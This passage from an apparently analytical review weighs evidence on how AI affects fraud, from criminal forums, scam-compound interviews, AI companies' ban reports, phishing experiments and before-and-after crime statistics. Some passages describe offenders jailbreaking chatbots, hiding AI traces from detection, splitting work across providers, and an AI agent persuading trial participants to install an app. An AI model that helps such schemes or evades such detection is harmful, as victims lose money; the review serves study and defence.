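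However, "execution" here covers only one community, where members discuss banks' defences and how to avoid triggering them. A scammer who uses ChatGPT to write love letters to a victim would have little reason to mention it there, and none of the nine communities specialises in romance or investment scams. The 8 mentions are therefore consistent with the idea that AI helps least with moving money, but they are weak evidence about its role in winning a victim's trust.

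Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the list of terms includes ChatGPT, with 375 matches, and other products that didn't exist before. A match also doesn't show that the writer used AI, since it could come from a joke or a news story.

Both studies found that offenders have adopted AI unevenly and that it has not transformed how cybercrime works in practice. Both also found more talk about chatbots built for crime than evidence that they matter. An earlier study of 160 threads, which Hughes and colleagues summarise, likewise found that offenders mostly tried to use or jailbreak mainstream chatbots and had little success with custom ones. Sundriyal and colleagues found AI mainly in hacking, while Hughes and colleagues found it mainly in spam and petty fraud. This difference may come largely from method, since searching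 for AI terms favours people who discuss AI as a subject over those who mention it in passing while describing a scheme.

Forum posts also come disproportionately from a few people. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of the content. Neither study covers private messages or invitation-only groups. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI is rare in the later stages because it has little use there, because it hasn't spread there yet, or because operators don't discuss it in semi-public forums.

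### Inside the scam compounds

People who worked in scam compounds describe much heavier use of AI. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, but asked about AI systematically only in 34 interviews, starting in late 2024. All 34 interviewees reported daily use of ChatGPT, and 30 mentioned reaching it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Interviewees also reported strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

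More advanced uses were less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 people described practices such as generating a different greeting for each target, sharing a library of successful prompts, or having one worker run several AI-written conversations at once. Nobody reported a compound that had fully automated trust-building. But Ling Li, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that in some centres AI already writes and sends the first messages to potential victims.

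The researchers found the 34 scam workers through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample was not random. If it had been, we could be 95% confident that at least about 92% of all scam workers used ChatGPT. Some of the 34 may also have worked in the same compound, in which case their answers would partly describe the same managers' decisions.

Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes a similar account from Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who says he spent four months in forced labour at KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. Okindo looked for American real estate agents on property websites and posed as a wealthy investor, such as a Texas cattle rancher who had made money in cryptocurrency. He used ChatGPT for local expressions. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he pasted the question into the chatbot and used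 its answer. The bosses still provided a day-by-day script for the week, and they expected workers to get at least two agents a day to deposit money. Reuters could not verify every detail, but a charity confirmed that Okindo was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and the outline of his account matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers.

One of two Burmese men who spoke to Reuters could compare the work before and after ChatGPT, because a gang had forced him into romance scams in 2022. He said that the chatbot transformed the job by letting him woo dozens of people at once with poems and flirtatious messages, and that victims trusted him more. His account is the closest the interviews come to evidence of uplift. But he had also gained experience in the meantime, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people are very bad at judging changes in their own productivity. Records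 from his compound would be more convincing, particularly if they showed the number of victims who paid, per worker, before and after ChatGPT.

Software made for this market is another kind of evidence. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. Di Girolamo works for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates security issues, and did the research with the Associated Press. One set, KT Smart Translation, connects to 14 messaging and social media platforms and translates chats in over 100 languages using ChatGPT, Google Translate and two other services. Its chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, can learn the background of a profession and suggest replies in character. The other set, 007TG, included a program that drafts automatic replies and tracks potential victims as a sales team tracks customers, and another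 that monitors workers' screens.

Code alone doesn't show how often scammers use a program's features. Di Girolamo couldn't establish which AI models, if any, the monitoring component used, and encryption hid part of the reply program. However, at least one worker has reported using KT. The AI Incident Database (2026) summarises the case of Koorimannil, who used the software during about a month of forced scamming. He said he was beaten for poor results and eventually paid 500,000 rupees ($5,300) for his release.

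Scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments that AP (2026) requested from the tracing company TRM Labs. That total is at most a measure of fraud that involved AI, and it doesn't show how much fraud AI added. The 007TG suite also offered bulk messaging, virtual phone numbers and ways to disguise a user's internet address, which would have helped scammers even without AI.

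The finding that AI doesn't lower the skill barrier also applies less well to the compounds. Hughes and colleagues wrote mostly about programming, whereas compound workers often lack fluency in the victim's language. Di Girolamo argues that translation lets bosses recruit workers whatever languages they speak. This could increase fraud by making labour easier to find, even if no individual message became more persuasive.

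### What AI companies see in their logs

AI companies can see part of this activity directly. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate and write messages and to create social media content, and OpenAI concludes that most were fitting AI into existing scams. One Cambodian group staged a WhatsApp conversation between an "investment expert" and several supposed investors, translating it all from Chinese at once. A centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its workers also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

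OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its members generated images of passports, legal notices and a trading platform. They also kept records of workers' debts and fines. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this and doesn't know the total losses.

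Anthropic has described a comparable pattern in espionage. According to Hughes and colleagues, the company claimed in a November 2025 report that hackers used its coding assistant to run ordinary open-source tools on a larger scale, without inventing new methods. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal suggesting that the hackers' attempts often failed.

OpenAI's reports show that detection can depend on luck and outside help. OpenAI began investigating the network in the July report after a lead from WhatsApp. One of the groups in the 2025 report sent a scam text to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI banned three more accounts after AP shared what it had learned about the compounds' software.

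Banned accounts are therefore not a representative sample of the accounts scammers use. Suppose scammers have 10,000 accounts with one AI company. They use 1,000 to produce messages in bulk, and the company catches 30% of these. They use the other 9,000 to polish an occasional sentence, and the company catches 1% of those. The company would ban 300 bulk accounts and 90 others, so bulk accounts would make up 77% of the bans but 10% of scammers' accounts.

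Scammers can also make themselves harder to find. OpenAI reports that scam centres often try to restart after a ban, so one group may appear several times. It also reports that some Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to remove dashes that might reveal AI writing. Many requests look innocent because translating an affectionate message, for example, is usually legitimate. Scammers can also divide their work between companies. The 007TG monitoring program could connect to more than 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, so no single company would see everything its users did.

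Logs also cover only the conversation with the chatbot. The company doesn't normally learn whether the scammer sent the message or the victim paid, and it can't know what the scammer would have written without AI. OpenAI's conclusion that scammers mostly use AI for old methods is favorable to the company, as is its estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. The conclusion about old methods is still credible, because former compound workers independently describe the same translation and message writing.

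### Newer agents and organised groups

Discussions on open forums leave out organised groups and may lag behind the newest AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Evidence from the compounds strongly supports the concern about organised groups. Insiders said they used ChatGPT every day while forum members were still debating whether chatbots were any use, so a lack of forum discussion about a tool is no evidence that syndicates aren't using it. But the syndicates' use was not especially advanced, since workers mostly copied text into a chatbot and pasted the answer back.

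To address the lag, Hughes and colleagues added threads up to July 10, 2026. They found that many more members now used Claude for coding, but newcomers still struggled to produce anything useful, and people often couldn't make money from finished projects. Agents mostly handled dull administrative work and ran bots. This update is weaker evidence than the original study because a language model selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read closely, and that method had earlier exaggerated the importance of coding.

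On Dread, the execution community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the extraction community did so after 27 months. If agents took equally long to spread from early 2026, they would reach those communities in mid-2027 and spring 2028, but this forecast rests on only eight mentions. The execution community had just three in about three years. At that rate, the first mention would take at least 18 months by chance roughly a fifth of the time.

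Scam compounds could adopt AI agents sooner. If access to a model becomes cheaper than trafficked labour, syndicates could replace many of their workers with agents long before anyone mentions it on Dread. AI would then write nearly every message, but fraud would increase only if the agents reached more people than the workers had, deceived them more often, or took more money each time.

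## Experiments on scam messages, and what they imply for losses

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to get a scam message written by AI or one written by a person, so a difference in the results comes from the messages and not from the skill or wealth of the gang behind them. Researchers can't make this comparison with complaints, interviews or chatbot logs. But for ethical reasons, these experiments end with a click, an installed app or an answer to a question, several steps before anyone would lose money.

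### Emails

The measured effect of AI depends largely on what it is compared with. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. Of those sent a generic spam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent an email written by a human expert. The click rate was also 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

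The AI emails therefore had 4.5 times the click rate of spam and did no better than the expert's emails. AI accounts for 78% of the clicks on its emails (3.5/4.5) if the scammer would otherwise have sent spam, and for none of them if the scammer would otherwise have hired the expert.

The groups had only about 25 people each, so the true gap between AI and the expert could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The emails also differed in more than who wrote them. The AI tool searched the web for each person and might mention one of their recent papers, while the expert wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to the whole group. The spam was also unusual, because the researchers had to tone it down until email programs stopped blocking it.

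A much larger experiment compared AI only with a skilled writer. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the security team of a large US university that regularly sends its staff fake phishing emails as training. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, and the team sent them to 9,129 employees. Of those who got a GPT-4 email, 5.4% entered information on the linked page, compared with 4.8% of those who got one of the professional's. That is 13% more, but allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5% fewer to 35% more.

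Most of GPT-4's lead came from one email, about reserving glasses for a solar eclipse. GPT-4 and the professional each wrote only one email per topic, so that email may just have been a good one. The pretext mattered far more than who wrote the email. About 11% of employees entered information when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, compared with about 1% when it offered them a job. The researchers had edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency. This isolates the effect of the wording but removes any advantage the professional might have gained by choosing a better pretext.

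The emails also bypassed the university's filters. Heiding and colleagues likewise made sure their control email would arrive, so neither experiment shows whether AI helps a message reach an inbox.

Some experiments have no comparison group. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters reporters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. They sent 268 emails, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. Heiding and Lermen call these people "successfully compromised", but the link took them to a page explaining the study. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful.

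The 11% is close to the 12% that generic spam got in the 2024 experiment, but the participants were different people who had signed up under different conditions, so the similarity doesn't show that AI emails work no better than spam. The 11% also isn't a measure of the harm AI added, because no older volunteers got human-written emails for comparison.

Two email studies from 2026 measured opinions instead of clicks. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI emails based on a target's social media posts as less suspicious than phishing emails from an archive. This is again a comparison with generic spam, and personal detail may explain much of the gap, since participants also found the more personal AI emails less suspicious than the less personal ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much workplace detail an AI-written email contained and asked people whether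 they would open the link. Because AI wrote every version, that design can show the effect of the detail but not of using AI.

### Conversations and calls

Romance and investment scams depend on weeks of conversation, which an experiment with one email can't reproduce. Alongside their interviews, Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long trial. They told participants to expect WhatsApp chats with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was actually an AI agent, which wrote daily summaries to keep track of earlier chats and restarted the conversation after a long silence. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

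Of the 22 participants who finished, 10 (46%) installed the AI's app and 4 (18%) installed the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described the AI partner's company as "almost addictive".

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their ordinary duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so they would probably have done better. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the tool. Compound workers already paste victims' messages into ChatGPT, so full automation would now replace people who use AI, while the study compared AI with people working without it.

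Experiments on political persuasion offer a stronger human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that randomly paired people with an AI or a human persuader. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts. Earlier email experiments had found rough parity, so newer models may have moved ahead of skilled people. But the platform stopped the human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept them from using AI, but also from using prepared scripts, which scam workers rely on. Changing someone's political opinion is also a different task from persuading them to hand over their savings.

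*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam phone calls made with six AI voice systems, or human versions of the same calls. Up to 36% said they would or might comply when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Across all five kinds of scam, the figure was 16.5%. Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones. People judging a recording know that nothing is at stake, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many would pay. The similarity between the ratings of AI and human voices is more useful, because listeners judged both under the same artificial conditions.

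Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by simulating the victim. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), AI models play both the buyer and the seller in a marketplace scam where the seller asks for money in advance. Such a simulation can show whether a model will carry out the scam, but not how many people would fall for it.

The table lists the experiments that recorded what people did, as opposed to what they said they would do.

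| Experiment | People | AI compared with | Outcome | AI | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, emails | 101 | Generic spam | Clicked | 54% | 12% | 4.5 |
| Heiding and colleagues, emails | 101 | Human expert | Clicked | 54% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | Communications professional | Entered information | 5.4% | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Briefly trained staff | Installed an app | 46% | 18% | 2.5 |
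| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | No one | Clicked | 11% | – | – |

The right comparison depends on the offender. A syndicate that has refined its scripts over thousands of victims resembles the skilled writer, so AI may do little to improve its messages in a language it already works in. Messages from a lone scammer with poor English are closer to the spam. None of these experiments tests the most common use that compound workers describe, which is having a chatbot rewrite a rough draft they wrote in a second language. Researchers could test this by sending some people the drafts and others the rewritten versions.

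### AI as an adviser

A chatbot might also help an offender by explaining how to commit fraud. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied this in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with law enforcement experts to write sequences of 12 requests about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, each running from planning the crime to expanding it. They put the requests to 14 models and had another model grade the answers on two scales, one for how readily an offender could use the material and one for how far it went beyond what a web search would find.

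Most answers were refusals or generic information, and only a small minority contained material that an offender could use immediately. Models without safety training helped more, and requests that sounded innocent got more help than openly criminal ones. Mai and colleagues conclude that the information current models provide gives offenders relatively little extra help unless they work hard to get around the safeguards.

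The comparison with web search is based on experts' judgement, because nobody measured how far a group of people got with a search engine. Mai and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest measuring it in future work. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

The result fits the evidence from criminal forums that chatbots do little for beginners. It is less informative about organised scams, whose managers already have established methods and mostly want translation and polished messages. AI could therefore score low on this test and still increase fraud.

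### From one step to total losses

Each of these experiments measures one step of a scam. A simple formula connects the steps:

losses = people contacted × reply rate × payment rate × average payment × share successfully moved

Suppose a gang texts 1,000,000 people in a month. One percent reply, 2% of those who reply pay, and they pay $5,000 on average. The gang moves 80% of the money out of reach before banks can stop it. Losses are then

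1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.80 = $800,000

If AI doubles the reply rate to 2% and nothing else changes, losses double to $1.6 million. A 13% improvement, the gap between GPT-4 and the professional writer, would raise losses to $904,000.

Now suppose the gang moves its money through 85 bank accounts belonging to "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts. Each account can pass on $10,000 a month before the bank closes it, so the gang can move at most $850,000. Before AI, the gang moved $800,000, so this limit didn't matter. With the doubled reply rate, victims send $2 million, but the gang can still move only $850,000. The share it moves falls from 80% to 42.5%, and losses rise by 6% instead of 100%. This assumes that banks return the money they stop. If they can't, victims' losses rise by more than the gang's income.

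Moving money has been a bottleneck in cybercrime since long before chatbots. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, notes that criminals can steal millions of passwords but have to recruit and manage money mules to empty the accounts. A thief gains nothing from a victim's banking password without a way to make an irreversible transfer.

The limit can change, because a gang with more paying victims than its accounts can handle has a reason to recruit more mules or switch to cryptocurrency. AI-made identity documents may also help it open accounts. If the limit is on the number of payments rather than their total value, the gang can also look for richer victims. The 6% is therefore better as a short-run estimate than as a forecast for several years.

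In their 2024 email study, Heiding and colleagues estimated how much a phishing email earns. They multiplied the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to a payment and by an average payment of $136. They based that share on rates from legitimate online sellers, with a middle value of 2.35%. By this estimate, an AI email earns about $1.72, costs five cents, and takes a minute of someone's time. They conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

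Much of this advantage comes from how they count labour. They count 30 minutes of work for every email from the human expert, but the expert wrote only one email for the whole group. By their count, at US wages, the expert loses $31 an hour and the AI makes $66. If the half hour is spread across all 25 or so recipients, the expert makes about $50 an hour. They also count 15 minutes for each copy of the generic spam, although a spammer can write one message and send it to a million people. AI has a real cost advantage when every email needs research on its recipient, but a much smaller one for mass mailings.

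In the voice study, Heiding and colleagues calculate that scam calls made by people are unprofitable at US wages, while several AI systems appear to make them profitable. They see the main risk as cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. Syndicates that use trafficked workers don't pay US wages, so AI calls might increase fraud by lone offenders in rich countries well before they change much in the syndicates' compounds.

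### Bottlenecks and saturation

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues propose studying cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. They ask what infrastructure a crime needs to get started, what keeps newcomers out, how the crime can grow, what slows its growth, why defenders fail to stop it and what eventually limits it. Improving one part of a business helps most if that part was holding the business back, and the same should be true of a scam.

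Labour is probably what limits romance scams, since most of the staff in a scam compound do nothing but chat. If AI lets each worker handle twice as many victims, the gang can take on twice as many without hiring anyone. The next limit might be the number of senior staff, who take over when it is time to ask for money. In mass phishing, software already sends the messages, so better text may just produce more stolen passwords than the thieves can use.

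Even a gang with no internal limits can run out of victims. Suppose some people would fall for a scam if it reached them at the right moment, and each has a 5% chance of that happening within a year. If scammers double their messages, the chance nearly doubles, to 9.75%. But if the chance was already 50%, doubling the messages raises it only to 75%, and if it was 90%, it rises only to 99%. Scammers also compete with each other, because a victim who has lost everything to one gang has no money left for another to take.

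If people receive many plausible scam messages written with AI, they may stop answering strangers, which would lower the reply rate for every scammer, including those who don't use AI. An experiment that sends a few emails to a few thousand people can't detect this, because it doesn't change how many scams everyone else receives. AI could therefore make a single message more successful in an experiment but have a smaller effect once all scammers use it.

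### Whom it pays to target

In the formula, the reply rate and the payment rate are separate numbers, but a change in one often changes the other. Herley's paper explains why. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but each reply requires a long conversation, and most people who reply never pay. Scammers therefore need to avoid wasting time on people who will drop out, and Herley argues that this is why they tell absurd stories about West African riches. Most people delete the email, and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

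A more believable message could even hurt such a scammer. Suppose it doubles the number of replies from 10,000 to 20,000, but none of the additional people pay. The payment rate falls from 2% to 1%, losses stay the same, and the scammer has twice as many conversations to manage. A researcher who measured only replies would report that AI had doubled the scam's success.

Cheap conversation changes this calculation. In Herley's model, a share d of the population is viable, meaning that they would pay if the scammer pursued them. The scammer gains G from each viable person and loses C on each of the others. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

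d > C/(G + C)

If a successful scam brings in $900 and a failed conversation costs $100 in labour, the scammer profits only if more than 10% of conversations succeed. If AI reduces the cost of a failed conversation to $9, about 1% is enough.

Most scammers don't pursue everyone, because they can partly tell who is promising. In the compounds, workers use the first few conversations to find out a target's age, job, family situation and investment experience before the team decides whether to continue. Gressel and colleagues report that teams drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Herley shows that a scammer maximizes profit by pursuing less and less promising people until the expected gain from the next one no longer covers the cost.

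One of Herley's examples assumes a scammer who, given one viable and one non-viable person, picks the right one 90% of the time. Applying that skill to 10,000 people, of whom 100 are viable, gives the following results for the two costs:

| Cost of a failed conversation | Viable people pursued | Others pursued | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 34 | 128 | 162 |
| $9 | 82 | 1,802 | 1,884 |

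When conversations are cheaper, the scammer finds 2.4 times as many victims but holds almost 12 times as many conversations. The extra victims are people scammers used to ignore because they seemed too sceptical or too poor to be worth the effort. The number of people who encounter an AI scammer could therefore grow much faster than the number who lose money, and a survey of scam attempts would overstate the growth in harm.

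The model assumes that every viable person is worth the same amount to the scammer. If the additional victims have less money, losses increase by a factor of less than 2.4. The scammer also has to be able to collect from 82 people instead of 34, which again raises the problem of moving the money.

### AI used for defence

Potential victims can use the same chatbots. OpenAI reports that people ask ChatGPT for help identifying scams millions of times a month. In each of the scam operations that OpenAI described in October 2025, ChatGPT had also told other users that the scheme was a scam.

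OpenAI estimates that these checks outnumber scammers' uses by up to three to one, but that ratio doesn't measure harm. A scammer can use ChatGPT once to write a text for 100,000 phones, while many people who ask about a suspicious message had no intention of paying. Suppose people make 3 million checks a month and 1% of the checks stop someone from losing $500, the median loss in Gallup's survey. ChatGPT would then prevent $15 million in losses a month, or $167 million if the average loss prevented were Gallup's mean of $5,578. If only one check in 1,000 stopped a loss, those totals would be $1.5 million and $16.7 million. OpenAI could narrow this range by asking a random sample of people who check messages what they had planned to do and what they did afterwards.

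Some experiments suggest that AI models give good advice about possible fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compares AI models with people asked to answer as knowledgeable advisers. An investor describes an investment and then pushes back against the advice. The models were better than the people at detecting fraud and resisting the pressure, but the experiment did not test whether a real investor would heed the warnings.

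Chatbots also seem to detect scams better when someone already suspects one. In the 2024 email study, Heiding and colleagues found that models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its intention. Gressel and colleagues ran their romance-scam chats through three common safety filters, which look for harmful content without anyone raising a suspicion. The filters flagged none of the chats. A friendly conversation looks harmless until the request for money, so help is least likely to reach the victims who trust the scammer most.

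A system that screens every message would reach those victims, but it needs a very low rate of false alarms. In its larger test, Heiding and colleagues' best model caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, its real false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Bethany and colleagues report that their university's filters delivered about 30 million emails over 90 days, and that the university later removed 40,944 of them as phishing. A model that caught 97% of those but had a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 300,000 legitimate emails.

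Banks can still stop a scam when the victim tries to pay. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails said he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Banks blocked suspicious payments with simpler rules long before they had modern AI, so his bank may have prevented this loss without AI.

A bank therefore can't measure its AI system's effect by the total amount the system blocks. Suppose a new system stops $100 million in fraudulent payments in a year. If the bank's old rules would have stopped $80 million of that, the new system added $20 million. If customers sent half of that $20 million to the scammers some other way, the new system prevented $10 million in losses. To measure this, the bank would have to run both systems on the same payments and find out what happened to customers whose payments only the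 new one stopped.

### What a net effect would require

Researchers can't find AI's net effect on fraud by subtracting a published figure for fraud that AI blocked from one for AI fraud. Both figures have to cover the same people and period, and exclude fraud that would have been committed or blocked with older tools anyway. They also need a common baseline, because attack and defence change each other's effects.

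Suppose a country would lose $100 million to fraud in a year if nobody used AI. Suppose also that offenders' use of AI doubles losses and defenders' use of AI reduces them by 40%.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders without AI | $100 million | $60 million |
| Offenders with AI | $200 million | $120 million |

The country actually loses $120 million, so the net effect of AI is an increase of $20 million. If only the offenders lost their AI, losses would fall to $60 million, so a research team studying that case would attribute $60 million in losses to AI. If only the defenders lost theirs, losses would rise to $200 million, so a team studying that case would credit AI with preventing $80 million. Both answers are correct, but subtracting the second from the first gives a net reduction of $20 million, which has the wrong sign.

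The error arises because each team assumes that the other side keeps its AI. To get the right answer, one team has to start from a world in which neither side has AI. Offenders' AI adds $100 million to losses in that world, and defenders' AI then removes $80 million. The difference is the correct $20 million, though only the $120 million can be observed.

Both teams would also have to account for displacement. If one bank's AI drives scammers to the customers of a bank without it, the first bank records a prevented loss, but the country's total losses stay the same.

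## Before-and-after studies of AI and of earlier technologies

To see what happened to crime as a whole once every offender could use a chatbot, researchers can compare totals before and after the technology spread. Experiments on single messages can't show this. Economists have made before-and-after comparisons for broadband, computer scientists have made them for police action against online attacks, and two researchers at the University of Cincinnati have tried one for ChatGPT.

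### How an interrupted time series works

Comparing the average before and after a date is misleading if the numbers were already rising. An *interrupted time series* therefore compares the later numbers with the earlier trend. For weekly reports of some crime, the usual equation is

reports = β₀ + β₁ × T + β₂ × A + β₃ × S + ε

T is the number of weeks since the data began. A is 0 before the event and 1 after it. S is the number of weeks since the event, and is 0 before it. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the weekly rise before the event. β₂ is the jump at the event, β₃ is the change in the weekly rise after it, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

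The counterfactual is the old trend carried forward, β₀ + β₁ × T. The estimated effect in any later week is β₂ + β₃ × S. This estimate measures the effect of the event only if the old trend would have continued without the event and nothing else changed at about the same time.

### A jump at ChatGPT's release

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change in reports to two public sites starting on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. On AbuseIPDB, system administrators report IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) that attacks or spam came from. On Chainabuse, people report cryptocurrency scams.

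Weekly reports of malicious IP addresses jumped by 1.12 million, with a standard error of 249,000. Weekly scam reports jumped by 722. The table compares these jumps with the level that the earlier trend predicts for the week of the release. Luu and Samuel don't report that level, but it can be calculated from their coefficients.

| | Malicious IP addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
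| Expected weekly reports at the release | 4.61 million | 950 |
| Jump | 1.12 million | 722 |
| Jump as a share of the expected level | 24% | 76% |
| 95% interval for that share | 14% to 35% | 44% to 108% |
| Change in the weekly trend | −16,670 | +10 |
| Excess over the old trend at the end | 6% | 103% |

The best estimate is that most of the excess in the first series had gone within a year of the release. The later decline was 16,670 per week, which adds up to nearly 800,000 over the 47 weeks after the release, or about 70% of the 1.12 million jump. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because 16,670 is small beside 1.12 million, but this overlooks that the decline accumulates each week. The decline is statistically uncertain, so the excess could have lasted longer.

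Luu and Samuel say they collected 281,115 scam reports from Chainabuse, but the fitted values in their regression add up to only about 163,000. In an ordinary regression of this kind, the fitted values add up to the total in the data, as they roughly do for the IP addresses. If the regression left out about 40% of the reports, the 76% figure may not describe the site as a whole.

It's also unclear how much the IP addresses have to do with fraud. Many attacks on servers come from software that scans the internet for weak passwords, which doesn't require persuasive messages. The number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of attackers too. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Bredolab, a network of hijacked computers that supposedly included 30 million machines but probably had around 3 million. Internet providers reassign addresses,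 so one infected machine can show up under many of them.

### Was it ChatGPT?

A week with many reports tends to follow another week with many reports, so 95 weeks of data contain less information than 95 independent observations would. As a check, Luu and Samuel refitted both series with a model that allows for this. The standard error of the jump in IP addresses rose to 307,000, but the jump remained clear.

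Luu and Samuel also worried that rising cryptocurrency prices might attract more scammers and inexperienced investors. When they include Bitcoin's price in the model, the estimated jump in scam reports is 700 a week, but the 95% interval now runs from 58 to 1,342, or roughly 6% to 140% of the expected level. The increase in the growth rate after the release is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although they still describe a "sustained rise" in their discussion.

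Controlling for Bitcoin's price doesn't account for everything that happened to cryptocurrency in November 2022. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Its customers couldn't withdraw their money, which made them good targets for scammers offering to recover it, and people elsewhere had new reasons to suspect and report a platform. Bitcoin's price fell in the collapse, so if the collapse also increased scam reports, a control that assumes rising prices bring more scams would not remove that effect.

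FTX seems unlikely to explain the jump in malicious IP addresses, but the time of year might. Some online attacks peak every year around the holidays, and the AbuseIPDB data contain only one December, immediately after the release. The model shows a jump that fades, but less than two years of data isn't enough to distinguish that from a seasonal peak. Another event that winter should have lowered the number of malicious addresses. In December 2022, police took down a group of websites selling denial-of-service attacks. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that such attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide for about six weeks.

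A *control series* would help with all of these problems. This is a second series affected by the same outside events but not by the technology, such as reports of a type of attack that chatbots can't help with. If both series jumped in December 2022, ChatGPT would probably not be the reason. Luu and Samuel mention that adding a control series can rule out alternative explanations, but they don't use one.

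The timing is also suspicious, because a jump on November 30 would require offenders to have started using ChatGPT on a large scale almost immediately. Hughes and colleagues write that criminals, like ordinary firms, adopt new technology slowly and piecemeal, with a lot of trial and error before a tool suits local needs. In a study of malicious email, Barracuda and its academic partners found that the AI share of spam grew steadily over more than a year. If ChatGPT had increased cybercrime gradually, we would expect most of the effect to appear in β₃, the change in trend, but β₃ is negative for IP addresses.

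The model can also produce a jump where there was none. Suppose a site receives 1,000 reports a week, and as it gains users over 20 weeks, the number rises steadily to 2,000 and stays there. If a researcher places the event halfway through the rise and has 48 weeks of data on each side, the equation gives a jump of about 630 reports in the week of the event, even though nothing happened that week and the rise had begun ten weeks earlier. Luu and Samuel tested only one date, November 30. They could have tested every week from, say, August 2022 to March 2023 to see whether that date fits better than the others.

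This kind of growth is plausible for both sites. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB and report addresses automatically, so a few large new users could add many reports. Chainabuse works with partner organizations, which could have the same effect. When the FTC redesigned its complaint form, the new design raised completed online complaints by 28% in a month without any change in fraud. That increase is larger than the 24% jump in IP addresses.

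A jump in both series is stronger evidence than a jump in one, because an explanation specific to one site can't account for the jump at the other. But growth at both sites and an eventful winter could easily have produced both jumps, and Luu and Samuel advise caution about causality. Their results are reasonable evidence that reports rose around the end of 2022, but weak evidence that ChatGPT was the reason.

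### Police action against sellers of attacks

The same method can be much more convincing when the event is sudden and researchers know what it should affect. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month or less. These attacks flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working, and the victims are often online gamers.

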